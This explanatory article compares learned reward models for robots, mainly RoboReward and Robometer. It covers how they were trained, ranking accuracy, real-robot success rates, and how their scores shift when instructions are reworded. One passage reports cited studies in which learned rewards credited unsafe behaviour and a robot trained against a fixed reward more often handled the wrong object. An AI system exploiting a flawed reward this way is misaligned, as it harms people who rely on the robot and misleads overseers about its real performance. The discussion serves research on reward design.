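Reward models trained on robot video remove the need to write code for each task. They take a video of the robot and a written instruction and return a score. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, and train it further on robot recordings. According to *Dream2Reward* (2026), most of the recent models judge progress, success, or which of two motions is better.

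Lee and colleagues trained their reward model, RoboReward, on 45,072 pairs of videos and scores to rate a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most existing recordings show robots succeeding, so the researchers created failures from them. For example, they kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to "clean the pot", or cut the video off before the robot had finished. Without these created failures, the smaller of the model's two versions was wrong by 1.45 points on average, compared with 0.85 when trained on all the data.

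The test set contained 2,831 examples from 14 kinds of robot, with instructions that were not in the training data. The larger version had the smallest average error of the 22 models tested, at 0.67 points, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. But no model did well everywhere, and RoboReward's error rose to 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot.

The researchers then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two new tasks. The table shows its success rate in 20 trials per task.

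| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward did much better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics, but not as well as a person who marked each attempt as a success or failure. It also saved less human work than one might expect. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per attempt, so the person judged at least 86 attempts per task. Judging 86 attempts would take about seven minutes at five seconds each.

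Another model, Robometer, learns from far more data. For *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) collected over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. For each frame, the model estimates how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which shows the better attempt.

Robometer learns from failed attempts that nobody has scored by comparing them with successful ones, which are assumed to be better. Its training also uses parts of successful videos played backwards as examples of lost progress. In one test, Robometer's estimate fell sharply when a robot dropped the marker it was carrying, while RoboReward's stayed high.

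To test it in unfamiliar conditions, the researchers used 976 recordings from three institutions. They covered six kinds of body, including human hands, and three of these were absent from Robometer's training data. The researchers measured how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

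Robometer scored 0.64 and the better version of RoboReward 0.50. If there were no ties, they ordered 82% and 75% of the pairs correctly. When the researchers trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, it scored 0.55, so both the method and the additional data seem to have helped.

An explicit reward can still help a robot that already follows many instructions. π0, a policy trained on data from many robots, succeeded in 20% of trials on a single-stage task that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues gave it. After 45 minutes or less of practice with Robometer's reward, it succeeded in 85%, compared with 55% using RoboReward. A person still had to reset the scene between attempts. Because π0 started with a low success rate, the result is little evidence of how much a reward would help on tasks that such policies already do well.

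The 45 minutes don't include the time spent making the training data. If each of the million recordings took a minute to make, together they took about 16,700 hours. If the finished model saved owners eight minutes per task, it would take 125,000 tasks to save that much time. However, Robometer reuses many existing datasets, and its developers have released the model for others to use, so an owner who benefits from it does almost none of the original work.

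Adapting the model to a new setting can still require data. Further training on a separate dataset of about 11,000 recordings of robot failures raised Robometer's τ on that dataset from 0.44 to 0.79. The vision-language model it was built from, adapted the same way, reached only 0.07.

### Whether the missing feature disappears

These results are evidence that pretraining can remove some missing-feature problems. Nobody had to write a feature for drawers or toy monkeys, or separately teach Robometer that dropping a marker is a setback. With a fixed feature list, an engineer might have had to add a feature for each of these, or the owner might have had to teach it.

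The laptop is a harder case because the route matters as well as the result. Under RoboReward's scoring guide, the score depends on whether the final state meets the requirements, so a cup that arrives safely can get a 5 whichever way it went. Robometer's training gives each frame of a successful demonstration a progress value equal to its position in the video. If the cup crosses the laptop in one successful four-frame video and goes around it in another, the values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in both. This gives the model little basis for scoring the second route higher unless other training examples mark the first as worse.

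The problem can move from the feature list into the training data. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 methods and concluded that a model that judges success, unless it is well grounded in the instruction, can reject only the kinds of failed ending its negative examples cover. They cite a real-robot experiment in which learned rewards gave too much credit to unsafe behaviour that human judges rejected. In another study they cite, training a robot against a fixed learned reward could increase both its success rate and how often it handled the wrong object.

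If the camera can't see the laptop, a video-based reward model has no better evidence about it than a robot without a laptop feature. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 reward models on recordings of real robots, including cases in which the available view did not show whether the robot had done the task. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones, but none signalled that the necessary view was missing. Their survey also describes ProgressLM, a model that can answer that a question is unanswerable, so developers can build in that option. A robot with a short feature list can sometimes detect that a feature is missing when its existing features explain a person's push badly.

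Even with good data and a clear view, the score can depend on how the owner words a request. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had models score 2,390 videos using about nine rewordings of each instruction, and discarded any rewording that seemed to change the meaning. They counted a contradiction when a model gave the same video a failing score (1 or 2) with one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) with another.

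| Model | Synonyms | Different sentence structure | Goal described instead of action, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward, smaller version | 3% | 7% | 9% |

These percentages count a video if any two of its wordings led to contradictory scores. A single rewording changed the verdict less often, about 10% of the time for GPT-5.1 in the last column. A larger model did not reliably help, but training on scored robot videos apparently did. RoboReward had some advantage because the test videos came from its own benchmark, although its training data did not include their original instructions. Later general models may be more consistent than those tested.

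The inconsistencies affected which motions the models chose. When Jeung and colleagues had models pick the best of several recorded attempts, models with fewer inconsistencies picked better attempts, even when their average errors were similar.

Consistent scores for reworded instructions don't help if the owner leaves something out. If the owner asks only for a cup of coffee, the model has to infer whether the laptop matters. Adding "and keep it away from the laptop" takes a few seconds and may replace hours of programming, provided the model interprets the instruction correctly and the laptop is in the camera's view. But the owner has to think of the laptop before the robot sets off, or notice the problem on the first trip.
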